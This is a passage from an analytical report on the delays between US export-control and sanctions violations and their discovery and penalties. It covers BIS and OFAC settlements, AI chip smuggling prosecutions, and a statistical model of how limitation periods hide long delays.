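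The median discovery lag was 2.0 years in the five BIS cases and 3.8 years in the six OFAC cases. Median processing times were almost equal, at 3.5 and 3.4 years. Slower discovery may therefore be part of why OFAC's cases look older, though one or two more cases could reverse the difference.

Five companies have a known date of internal discovery, which is when their lawyers, managers or compliance staff recognized a possible violation. Salespeople sometimes knew the facts much earlier, as at Cadence.

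| Case | How the company found out | Company's discovery lag (years) | Time from then to the penalty (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teledyne FLIR | Review of how it classified its cameras, 2018 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Interactive Brokers | Sanctions review begun in 2018 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Rice Lake | Tip, late 2021 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Extreme Networks | Whistleblower, April 2022 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Cadence | Customer check, September 2020 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
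| Median | | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Interactive Brokers is the clearest example of discovery through an internal audit. According to Compliance Week's *Interactive Brokers to pay $11.8M to settle thousands of U.S. sanction violations*, the broker began the review on its own initiative and found, among other faults, a bug in the system meant to block customers in sanctioned places by their internet address. The last violation was in January 2024, so the review can't have found everything at the start, and the two-year lag applies at best to the oldest violations.

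Rice Lake, the scale manufacturer, learned from a tip that its products were on sale in Iran. Willkie reports that the company immediately told its Italian subsidiary to stop selling to the distributor. The tip came at about the time of the last export, so late discovery does not explain why the case took another 4.7 years to settle.

The other 14 of the 28 cases have no confirmed discovery date for either side, and including them could change all these medians substantially. Official papers can be vague about the date even when a company reported itself. In BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the only clue to the date is that the company investigated "upon learning of" the transfers. The announcement of the Bosch settlement on BIS's *News and Updates* page mentions a voluntary self-disclosure but gives no date for it.

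### Extreme Networks

Extreme Networks had three chances to discover its violations: a review of an acquisition, a whistleblower's report and a call from a journalist. In March 2018 its Russian subsidiary bought customer contracts from another business. One contract named MMZA, a Moscow missile manufacturer, as the customer. MMZA was not on the sanctions list at the time, but its majority owner was, and OFAC treats any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties as sanctioned too. Extreme's compliance staff reviewed the purchase, including that contract, but did not recognize that MMZA was sanctioned. A better check would have caught this six months before the first violation in the OFAC case.

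The subsidiary then sold MMZA equipment and software through nine more orders. According to Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026), the subsidiary's staff entered a different Russian company in the customer database and told MMZA's employees to register for online support under that company's name. Seven of the nine orders still listed MMZA email addresses or its Moscow office as the destination. In October and November 2020, compliance staff asked the distributor for the customer's website, and both times the distributor sent MMZA's. The distributor then said this had been a mistake, and Extreme approved the orders. If compliance staff had recognized the customer that October, the company's discovery lag would have been 2.1 years instead of 3.6.

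A whistleblower reported some of the misconduct in April 2022, a month after the sales ended. Extreme investigated with outside lawyers, then reopened the investigation when it received more allegations several months later. It was still investigating in October 2022 when a journalist contacted the company with evidence that the Russian staff might have broken the law on purpose. Extreme reported itself to the Justice Department days before the article appeared, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

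The settlements with OFAC and the Justice Department came four years later, on 27 October 2026. Some of that time went into finding out who was responsible. In an early securities filing, described in CRN's *Extreme Networks Says IT Gear Sold To Russian Weapons Maker By Distributor*, Extreme blamed the distributor and a former employee who had gone to work there. OFAC found that the subsidiary's own staff had dealt directly with MMZA and hidden its name. The case involved less than $500,000 in sales, but Extreme gave prosecutors nearly 400,000 documents, some with translations.

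### Banks, freight forwarders and customs officers

Banks also check payments, so a bank may notice a forbidden sale before the seller does. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company with nine employees, sold spare parts to a can factory in Russia. It regularly checked the customer against US lists of restricted parties and found no match. But in February 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to send many more kinds of industrial goods to Russia, including these parts. The first illegal shipment went out four weeks later, on 23 March.

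In December 2024, 21 months after that shipment, the company's bank refused to process two payments because of the embargo on Russia. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Container Manufacturing Ltd* (2026), the company asked its lawyers whether it needed a licence, but it also asked the Russian customer about reissuing the orders in a partner's name. It shipped parts twice more in March 2025, with papers describing a Turkish intermediary as the "direct consumer". BIS contacted the company at about that time. It is not clear whether the bank had alerted the agency.

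Container Manufacturing paid $1 million in August 2026 over parts worth $264,721. BIS used emails and shipping instructions to show that the company had made the last two shipments despite a warning. Those records were less than three months old when BIS contacted the company.

Freight forwarders, which arrange transport for other companies, see delivery addresses and paperwork that might reveal a violation. BIS announced in April 2023 that it would be more lenient with a violator that had reported another party's possible violation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forwarder Penalty for Export Violations Eased for Informing on Another Company* describes a forwarder that avoided a fine this way. The forwarder's cooperation led to two seizures of goods, and the forwarder later helped BIS investigate another company.

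It is unclear whether a forwarder, or anyone else outside BIS, reported Solventum. In spring 2026, the Minnesota company agreed to pay $1.6 million for helping to supply membrane contactors, devices that remove gas from liquids, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. Nine went to one company on 1 January 2021, weeks after BIS had listed it, and 87 went to the other, SMIC's southern subsidiary, between December 2023 and January 2024. According to Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026), Solventum's order papers called the subsidiary "SMSC", an alias printed on the Entity List.

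BIS had partly suspended Solventum's licences for the SMIC subsidiary in November 2023, so it already knew about the customer and may have found the later sale through its own licensing files. The settlement came a little over five years after the first violation and two years after the last. Adding Solventum and Container Manufacturing to the nine BIS cases would lower the median lag from the last violation from 3.6 years to 3.0.

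The dated cases are too few to rank the routes to discovery by speed. Three companies that found violations through their own checks took between 1.3 and 5.0 years, and the two that relied on a tip or a whistleblower took 2.3 and 3.6 years. Customs officers were much faster in the Pegasus case, but they could inspect the packing machine itself. Inspectors at US ports can't do that when a buyer resells goods that are already abroad.

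### Whether self-disclosure shortens the delay

OFAC halved Extreme's starting penalty, from $3,399,300 to $1,699,650, because Extreme had reported itself, and then took off another 10%. IMG Academy, a Florida sports school, got no credit for self-disclosure because OFAC was already investigating when the school came forward, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Enforcement Update*.

The Justice Department generally declines to prosecute a company that reports in time, cooperates and fixes the problem, as it did with Bosch in June 2026. It decided that Extreme had reported too late because press coverage was imminent, though OFAC gave the company credit for self-disclosure. Extreme still avoided prosecution by signing an agreement and paying about $976,000, half of which OFAC counted towards its own penalty.

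When companies report their own violations, BIS has nearly always responded with a warning letter or no action, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Exceptions include Exyte and two companies fined in 2024. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, paid $500,000 over 74 shipments to a Chinese company on the Entity List, and Integra Technologies paid $3.3 million for sending transistors and related products to Russian users.

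In CNAS's *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019), the political scientist Bryan Early argues that large penalties and leniency for companies that report themselves reinforce each other, since a company that fears a huge fine has more to gain from coming forward. Early also expects these incentives to make companies invest more in preventing violations. Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if BIS starts fining more of the companies that come forward, others may deal with their violations internally and not report them.

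The incentives mainly affect what a company does after it finds a violation. Extreme took 3.6 years to find its violations and about six months to disclose them, so reporting them immediately would have saved only about six months of the eight years between the first violation and the settlement.

The published cases do not show that self-disclosure speeds up the rest of the process. Teledyne FLIR, Interactive Brokers, Rice Lake and Extreme reported themselves and were penalized a median of 5.9 years after they discovered the violations. In the nine cases in the first table without a credited self-disclosure, the median processing time was 2.9 years.

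This comparison is biased against self-disclosure in several ways. For the four companies, the count starts when they discovered the violations, so it includes their internal investigations. For the other nine, it starts with a subpoena or some other visible step, perhaps long after officials began looking. The settlements with Teledyne FLIR and Interactive Brokers also covered violations that occurred years after the first discovery. Because BIS closes most disclosures without a fine, the ones that end in a public penalty are unusually serious.

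The delay between disclosure and settlement can vary widely even at one company. Teledyne FLIR's settlement came about a year after one of its disclosures and more than seven years after another. In *Launch of Voluntary Self-Disclosure Portal* (February 2026), OFAC promised to acknowledge online reports more quickly. That may help with paperwork, but the agency still has to investigate what a company reports.

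### When a company must stop deleting records

Under the Export Administration Regulations, once BIS or another agency has asked for a record, even informally, the company holding it may not destroy it without the agency's written permission. The ban applies even if the normal five-year retention period is over, and it also covers records connected with a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS.

A company's duty to preserve records can begin before an agency contacts it. Courts expect a company to suspend routine deletion once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit or an investigation. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not started.

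Extreme probably had to start preserving records in April 2022, when it received the whistleblower's report and consulted outside lawyers. The date is less clear for Container Manufacturing. It took legal advice about its Russian sales in April 2024, but a court might decide that it had no reason to expect an investigation until the bank refused the payments that December.

A company with no reason to expect an investigation can keep deleting records under its usual policy. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court noted that businesses commonly have policies for keeping and destroying documents, and that managers do nothing wrong by telling employees to follow them in ordinary circumstances.

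For evidence, the time to discovery can therefore matter more than the time to the penalty. Suppose each of the 11 violators in the first table had deleted its records after exactly five years unless it knew of an investigation. In every case except that of the individual who advised the Iranian software company, records of the first violation would have survived until the first known sign of government knowledge. The penalty came within five years of the first violation in only four cases. In most of the other seven, the longer wait would not have mattered, because the violator would have had to stop deleting records once it learned of the inquiry.

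If investigators had needed two more years to reach another company with useful records, such as a distributor or a data-centre operator, a five-year retention period would have preserved that company's records of the first violation in about seven of the 11 cases.

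## AI chip smuggling cases since 2022

BIS first broadly restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. By early December 2026, US prosecutors had made public at least six criminal cases over AI chips. The charges became public a median of 2.6 years after the alleged conduct began and 0.8 years after the last dated shipment, order or payment. The corresponding figures for BIS's settlements over other goods were 5.3 and 3.6 years. The chip cases look faster partly because the chip rules are new, and partly because their lags are measured to the criminal charge, before any trial.

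### The six US prosecutions

In the table, the first-violation lag runs from the start of the alleged conduct, which can be long before the first chip shipment. The last-violation lag runs from the last shipment, order or payment with a known date. Incomplete dates follow the same rules as in the OFAC and BIS tables.

| Case | Alleged conduct | First known government step | Charges public | First-violation lag (years) | Last-violation lag (years) |
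|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | October 2022 to July 2025 | Office search, about late July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | September 2023 to November 2025 | Officers stop an export, undated | 19 November 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Hao Global, Houston | October 2024 to May 2025 | BIS detains a shipment, February 2025 | 8 December 2025 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Super Micro associates, New York | October 2023 to December 2025 | Commerce Department inspection, December 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
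| Zheng, Kelly and English, Georgia | May 2023 to April 2024 | None published | 25 March 2026 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| EarthMade Computer, Los Angeles | 2023 to 2024 | None published | 1 October 2026 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The ALX case has the oldest alleged exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, and payments from Hong Kong and China. Agents arrested the two defendants on 2 August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). Agents had searched the company's office only days before, but the investigation must have started earlier, because the complaint also draws on export and business records. The complaint alleges that a December 2024 shipment was falsely labeled, so an official may have opened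 it at the time.

The Tampa defendants allegedly planned for 13 months before their first export. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says they sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 of the newer H200 chips. Counting from the first export instead of the start of the conspiracy would halve the first-violation lag to 1.1 years.

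In five of the six cases, prosecutors charged at least one defendant with conspiracy, which usually gives them more time to bring charges. In the sixth, ALX, the complaint alleges violations of ECRA itself. Smuggling charges are also common, and the Tampa and EarthMade indictments include conspiracy to launder money.

At least two people have pleaded guilty. Alan Hao Hsu and the company he owned, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Hsu's plea came about a year after the scheme in his case began, and Sun's came about three years after the scheme in his.

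### Houston

BIS intercepted one of Hsu's shipments within about three months of the first leaving the country, the shortest known discovery lag in the six cases. According to The Wire China, which reconstructed the scheme from court papers, Hsu bought Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo and lied about who would receive them. The first batch left in November 2024, and BIS agents detained the second in February 2025 when Hsu tried to send it through Atlanta.

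The scheme continued for another three months. Shipments went through warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's name with a made-up brand. In early May, somebody told agents about chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent two days later and then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and an associate paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled.

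Agents arrested Hsu that month, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster. The case became public on 8 December, two months after he pleaded guilty, so more than half of the 1.1-year lag came after the arrest, while the case was still secret. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty.

### Super Micro

The largest case concerns people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker that is not a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and Sun had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of these servers allegedly went on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in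 scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023.

Super Micro's compliance staff inspected the buyer's warehouse in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the staff were looking at non-working replicas. If the staff had recognized them as replicas, the company's discovery lag would have been about 1.8 years.

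Before the Commerce Department inspected the servers in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment only three months after the inspection, so their investigation probably began before it. The government's discovery lag was therefore at most about 2.2 years.

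The inspectors could have made the buyer's deception much harder by asking for recent usage records from the chips themselves, because a replica with a real serial number still can't run a program.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. According to EconoTimes, his next court date is in May 2027 and Sun's sentencing is in September 2027. The manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is still at large.

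### The slower cases

In the Georgia case, no chips left the seller, but the charges still took almost three years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the defendants ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a Thai company. In January 2024 the seller noticed that someone copied on its emails had a company in China. The chip manufacturer then could not verify the Thai buyer, and the deal fell through. A second order in April 2024 also failed.

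The seller therefore had reason for suspicion about eight months after the alleged conspiracy began, and the charges came more than two years after that. It is unclear when either company contacted the government. Prosecutors rely heavily on the defendants' messages. One defendant allegedly told another that nobody could use their conversation as evidence against them because they were only talking. The oldest messages date from June 2023 and were about 2.8 years old when prosecutors made them public.

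EarthMade's owner, Greg Lui, faces charges over more than $300 million of servers. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A grand jury indicted Lui on 29 September 2026, two days before his arrest. Prosecutors say only that the conduct began in 2023, so the first-violation lag could be from 2.8 to 3.7 years.

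Many of these schemes sent chips first to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Exporters generally needed no licence to send them to Malaysia or Singapore at the time, so the shipment could look legal when it left the United States. According to EconoTimes, in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for all three countries, plus Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers based in the United States. BIS would then have an application to check before the chips left and could discover this kind of scheme sooner, though the requirement would help less if the exporter never applied.

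### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore charged three men with fraud on 27 February 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The alleged lies date from 2023 and 2024, so roughly 1.7 years passed between the first one and the charges. Singapore's law minister said the authorities had acted on an anonymous tip. Because the charge is fraud against the suppliers, prosecutors don't need to prove a breach of US export law, but they do need evidence of what the buyers said and where the servers were meant to go.

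On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and employees of Super Micro. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the case concerns 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. EconoTimes reports that 74 of them allegedly reached China. Nvidia introduced the B300 in 2025, so any sales of these servers took place less than two years before the charges.

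### The TSMC-made chips in Huawei's processors

One suspected violation came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses electronics, took apart an AI processor made by the Chinese company Huawei. Inside, TechInsights found a piece of silicon manufactured by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. US rules had forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020.

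TSMC reported the matter to the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, about four times the penalty Applied Materials later paid.

The delivery dates are not public, so the exact lags can't be calculated. The discovery lag was at most about four years, counting from September 2020, and probably shorter, since Sophgo's orders came later. TSMC was not known to have settled with BIS by August 2026, 22 months after the laboratory's finding. If the case is still open and TSMC has not signed a tolling agreement, the limitation period for the earliest deliveries may now be a concern for BIS.

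A laboratory could have made the same finding years later if it could obtain one of the processors, even if nobody had kept any records. But examining the silicon revealed only who had manufactured it. Connecting it to Sophgo required TSMC's design and order records, and tracing the chips from Sophgo to Huawei would require more records, probably from companies in China that can ignore a BIS subpoena.

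### Why the lags look short

These lags cannot be longer than the October 2022 rule has existed. The lag in the ALX case, 2.8 years, was the longest possible in August 2025. Many of the chips are newer than the rule, which limits the lags further. For example, Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so a 2025 case over that chip could not involve a sale more than two years old.

Cases that investigators solve quickly become public first. The three US cases announced in 2025 had a median first-violation lag of 2.2 years, compared with 2.9 years for the three announced in 2026. The median last-violation lag rose from 0.5 to 1.9 years. With only three cases in each year, the increases could be chance, but we would also expect them if slower investigations are only now producing charges. Some schemes from 2023 may still be unknown to the government, and others may be under investigation or charged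 in sealed indictments.

How long a case takes to come to light also depends on whether the time is counted to criminal charges or to a civil settlement. None of the nine BIS settlements timed earlier in this report involves AI chips, and there has hardly been time for one. If BIS took its median of 5.3 years to settle a case over a sale in October 2022, the settlement would come in early 2028. Criminal charges can come sooner, especially when investigators interrupt a scheme and have to arrest people before they flee, which is not a concern in a civil case against a company that misread the rules. In Houston and Tampa, officers stopped exports that were already under way.

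### How much of the smuggling the charges cover

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The US charges cover perhaps 90,000 chips over several years, but most of that figure is inferred from prices.

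One of EarthMade's alleged orders was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. A server of this kind usually holds eight chips, so each chip and its share of the rest of the server comes to about $35,000. The table uses that price for the Super Micro and EarthMade cases. It leaves out the Georgia case, where both orders failed.

| Case | Alleged quantity | Approximate number of chips |
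|---|---|---|
| Super Micro associates | $2.5 billion of servers bought | 71,000 |
| EarthMade | More than $300 million of servers | 8,500 |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, some intercepted | 7,000 |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | A few thousand at most |
| Janford Realtor | 400 chips exported, others stopped | 400 exported |

The Super Micro figure is the least certain. Newer servers cost more, and if the price per chip were twice as high, the estimate would fall to about 36,000 chips. Prosecutors also have not said that every server in the $2.5 billion went to China. They say $510 million of servers did go there in a few weeks of spring 2025. At the lower price, those servers would have held about 14,500 chips, which is more than the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range for all of 2024.

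The comparison also depends heavily on when it is made. At the start of 2026, public US charges covered roughly 10,000 chips. The Super Micro indictment alone may have raised that to roughly 80,000, and another case of that size would nearly double the new total.

A larger number of chips may have reached Huawei through TSMC. The policy analyst Lennart Heim estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million pieces of silicon matching the Sophgo design. Huawei still had to package these with memory, and some of its processors use two, so the figure is not directly comparable with counts of finished Nvidia chips. Nobody has been charged over them, so counts based on prosecutions leave them out.

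An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, partly because Nvidia does not repair or support them. Heim agreed that schemes like the one in Houston are probably too small to supply the largest AI projects, but said such quantities could be useful to research institutions or the military. A few hundred chips might be enough for those users, and a scheme of that size is easier to miss than one involving billions of dollars of servers.

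## Why published cases understate the delay

If BIS first learns of an illegal shipment six years after it took place, the five-year limitation period has usually ended, so BIS has no case to announce and the six-year delay never enters the data. Statisticians call this *truncation*. The data include only delays shorter than some cut-off, so the average delay comes out too low.

### How much a cut-off can hide

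In the simplest model of discovery, the government has the same chance of finding a violation in every month after it happens, however old the violation is. Delays then follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and progressively fewer long ones. Let *m* be the true mean delay in years and *L* the cut-off. The share of violations that stay hidden past the cut-off is:

missing share = e^(−L/m)

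where e is about 2.718. The mean delay among the violations found in time is:

observed mean = m − L/(e^(L/m) − 1)

The true mean m is the average of the mean delays for observed and missing violations, weighted by each group's share of all violations. Because the chance of discovery never changes, a violation still hidden after L years takes another m years on average to come to light, so the missing violations have a mean delay of L + m. Substituting that value and solving for the observed mean gives the formula.

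Suppose the true mean delay is five years. With a five-year limit, the observed mean is 5 − 5/(e^(5/5) − 1), or about 2.1 years, and 37% of cases are missing. With a ten-year limit, the observed mean is about 3.4 years and 14% of cases are missing.

| True mean delay | Observed mean, five-year limit | Missing, five-year limit | Observed mean, ten-year limit | Missing, ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
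| 2 years | 1.6 years | 8% | 1.9 years | 1% |
| 5 years | 2.1 years | 37% | 3.4 years | 14% |
| 10 years | 2.3 years | 61% | 4.2 years | 37% |
| 20 years | 2.4 years | 78% | 4.6 years | 61% |

In this model, the observed mean is always less than half the cut-off. With a five-year cut-off, doubling the true mean from 10 to 20 years raises the observed mean by only about five weeks.

This makes it nearly impossible to estimate the true delay from published cases. In the five BIS cases with a known first sign that the government knew, the discovery lag averaged 2.2 years. With a five-year cut-off, that implies a true mean of about seven years, with about half of all violations missing from the published cases. But an average of 2.0 years would imply a true mean of about four years, and an average of 2.4 would imply about 21. With only five cases, a one-year error in a single discovery date would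 shift the average by 0.2 years.

The time investigations take makes published cases understate the delay even more. If BIS needs two years between discovering a violation and issuing a charging letter, any violation it discovers more than three years after the fact will be too old to charge. If the true mean discovery lag were five years, the mean in published cases would then be only 1.4 years, and 55% of violations would be missing from them.

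### What the model leaves out

Tolling agreements and waivers let agencies penalize violations after the limitation period would have ended. Five of the nine BIS settlements timed above include conduct more than five years old, so the five-year limit is not a strict cut-off for companies that settle. It is closer to one for a company that refuses to sign a tolling agreement or waiver.

The model also treats each violation as a separate event, but many companies break the rules for years. If a company ships forbidden goods every month for four years and BIS finds out six years after the first shipment, the first 12 shipments are too old to charge, but BIS can still bring a case over the other 36. A limitation period therefore keeps fewer whole cases out of the published record than the formula suggests.

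Charging only the newer shipments can hide when the conduct began. If BIS charged only the 36 newer shipments, the published first-violation lag would run from the oldest of those and would be about five years instead of six.

The assumption that the chance of discovery stays constant is probably too optimistic, because evidence disappears over time. Some violations never come to light, so they have no delay to measure.

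### Whether BIS's cases cluster just under five years

Three BIS settlements came close to a five-year deadline. Exyte's order came 60 days before the fifth anniversary of its first violation, and Applied Materials settled 40 days before the fifth anniversary of its first completed shipment. Coastal PVA's settlement came 32 days before the fifth anniversary of its first violation, which BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026) dates to about 15 May 2021.

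The full tables give only weak support for a cluster.

| Time from first violation to penalty | BIS cases | OFAC cases |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4.5 years | 1 | 4 |
| 4.5 to 5.0 years | 3 | 1 |
| 5.0 to 5.5 years | 1 | 1 |
| More than 5.5 years | 4 | 10 |

Three of the nine BIS cases fall in the last six months before the five-year mark, compared with one of the 16 OFAC cases. If the four cases in that window were picked at random from all 25, at least three would be BIS cases about 12% of the time. Counting Applied Materials from its first completed shipment, instead of from the earlier attempt, would lower that figure to 4%. But Plexon falls inside the window by only a week, and treating it as outside, with Applied Materials still counted from the attempt, would raise the figure to 29%. The six-month window was also chosen after seeing the cases, which makes any pattern look more convincing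 than it is.

A clear cluster of cases just below the cut-off would suggest that officials were hurrying to finish before a deadline. It would not be a sign of truncation, because truncation removes the delays above the cut-off and leaves the shorter ones unchanged.

BIS has a reason to issue a settlement order within five years of the oldest violation. In its settlements with Exyte and Applied Materials, the limitation period pauses from the date of the order until the company has met its obligations. An order issued by then lets BIS bring the oldest charge later if the company fails to pay.

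The Bosch order of June 2026 is a counterexample to the deadline explanation. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch had supplied Huawei with about $72 million of sensors and software, and BIS settled nine months after the fifth anniversary of the first violation. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS charged 109 violations, so it could have lost the oldest ones and still had a large case. Coastal PVA's case also gives the explanation little support. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million, well below the maximum of about $6.4 million for the 17 newer charges alone, so it had little to gain from bringing the oldest charge before the deadline.

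A shared starting date explains the three close cases at least as well. All three companies made their first illegal shipments to SMIC within five months of its listing in December 2020, and BIS settled with all of them between January and April 2026. Those dates alone would make the lags similar. Kharon, which researches sanctions and export-control risks, found that almost every BIS case in that period involved SMIC. BIS may have worked through the SMIC cases as a group because their deadlines were approaching, and then both explanations would be partly right. Solventum, another SMIC supplier, settled shortly after its own five-year mark.

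The effect of the limit should show more clearly in the lag from the last violation, because an agency loses a whole case only when the last violation is too old. Eight of the nine BIS settlements came within 3.8 years of the last violation, and Vizocom's came after 6.8. None came between 3.8 and five years, so there is no sign that BIS was settling cases just before they expired entirely. But this gap doesn't show that long delays are rare. Even with a true mean of five years and a strict five-year cut-off, the model would put only about one case in six in that range, so a sample of eight could easily include none.

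### Cases that end without a public penalty

Some unpublished matters probably had shorter delays than the published cases, so leaving them out makes the delay look longer than it is. In the year to September 2025, BIS sent about 41 warning letters for every export-control settlement, but it does not publish the dates of the violations behind those letters. BIS's 2024 penalty guidelines favour non-monetary penalties for lower-value violations with few aggravating factors, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. These simple matters should take less time to investigate than the Cadence case did.

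The effect on the average could be large. Suppose BIS sent its 455 warning letters an average of two years after the first violation, and its 11 settlements took an average of 5.3 years. The average for all 466 matters would then be about 2.1 years. However, BIS may also use warning letters to close matters that have become too old to charge, and the delays in those matters would be long.

BIS also stops many shipments before they leave, and reports that it detained 705 and seized 232 in the same year. Some of the detained shipments were presumably legal, and others were attempted violations that officers caught within days. Few of them will lead to a published penalty, so the case tables omit very short delays as well as very long ones.

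The BIS table also omits at least one fairly quick settlement. Eleview International, a Virginia freight company, and its co-defendants admitted export violations from 2022 and 2023 after reaching plea agreements with federal prosecutors. BIS handled the case under its 2025 procedures, which suggests that the settlement came at most about four years after the first violation.

These omissions matter less for serious violations that companies hide. A company hiding a violation is unlikely to report itself or present its goods honestly for inspection, so the delays missing from published cases of this kind are probably the long ones.

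### Why ten-year delays will appear late

The maximum age at which OFAC can still penalize a violation is rising. Leaving aside tolling agreements, it goes from five years in April 2024 to about 7.6 years in December 2026 and ten years in April 2029.

If the true mean delay stayed at five years, the observed mean in the model would rise from 2.1 years in April 2024 to 2.9 in December 2026 and 3.4 in April 2029. An analyst might conclude that OFAC was getting slower when only the cut-off had changed. The OFAC cases timed above show no such rise yet, but there are only eight per year, and many include older violations that OFAC reached by other means.

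OFAC can impose a penalty more than a year after its first formal notice, as it did with Gracetown, so the public may not hear of the first ten-year cases until 2030.

New restrictions have a similar problem, because the delays seen so far can't be longer than the rules have existed. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2024) found that by early 2024, nearly two years after Russia invaded Ukraine, OFAC had not yet brought a public case under the powers created after the invasion. Because enforcing the Russia sanctions was a priority, the firm attributed this to the length of investigations.

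The ten-year limit will allow a better test of how many cases a five-year limit hides. From 2029, researchers can count the OFAC cases in which even the last violation was more than five years old when OFAC issued its first formal notice. A large number would mean the old limit had hidden many cases, though researchers would still have to separate late discoveries from investigations that OFAC let run longer because it had more time.

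### What research on cartels can add

Economists who study cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers, also see only the offenders that get caught. They have disagreed about which way this biases estimates of how long cartels last. Some argued that discovered cartels have shorter lives than the rest because discovery ends them early, and others that discovered cartels have longer lives because very short-lived ones disappear before anyone notices them.

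Harrington and Wei (2017) tested these arguments with a model in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* Each year in the model, a cartel may collapse by itself or the authorities may discover it. If every cartel faces the same two risks, the discovered cartels are a representative sample and last exactly as long on average as all cartels do, even though discovery cuts them short.

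However, the length of discovered cartels doesn't show how many others escape discovery. Suppose cartels have a 10% chance of collapsing each year and a 5% chance of being discovered. They last 6.9 years on average, and if a newly collapsed cartel is as easy to find as an active one, the authorities eventually discover about a third of them. If the two chances are swapped, cartels last just as long, but the authorities discover about two-thirds.

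Researchers have often overlooked this. A study of 184 American price-fixing convictions estimated the yearly chance of discovery and conviction at 13% to 17%, and later work treated about 15% as the chance of getting caught. Harrington and Wei show that the figure measures the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, so it is an upper limit on the chance of discovery.

The same problem applies to export controls, with loss of evidence in place of collapse. Suppose that each year investigators have a 10% chance of finding a violation and the last useful evidence has a 10% chance of disappearing. The average delay in published cases would be 5.3 years, compared with 10 years if the evidence never disappeared. Published delays alone can't show whether investigators find violations quickly or evidence disappears quickly.

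Harrington and Wei also let the risks differ between cartels. Easily discovered cartels are then over-represented and don't last as long, which makes the average duration too low. But cartels that collapse easily often end before they are discovered, which makes it too high. In their simulations, the error was usually below 20% and at most about 37%.

That reassuring result does not apply here, because their model has no limitation period. Suppose half of all export violations are easy to find, with a mean discovery lag of two years, and half are hard to find, with a mean of 20. The true mean is 11 years. A five-year limitation period hides 8% of the easy violations and 78% of the hard ones, so the observed mean is only 1.7 years. An analyst who assumed that all violations were equally hard to find would infer a true mean of 2.5 years and estimate that 14% of violations were missing, when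 the real share is 43%.

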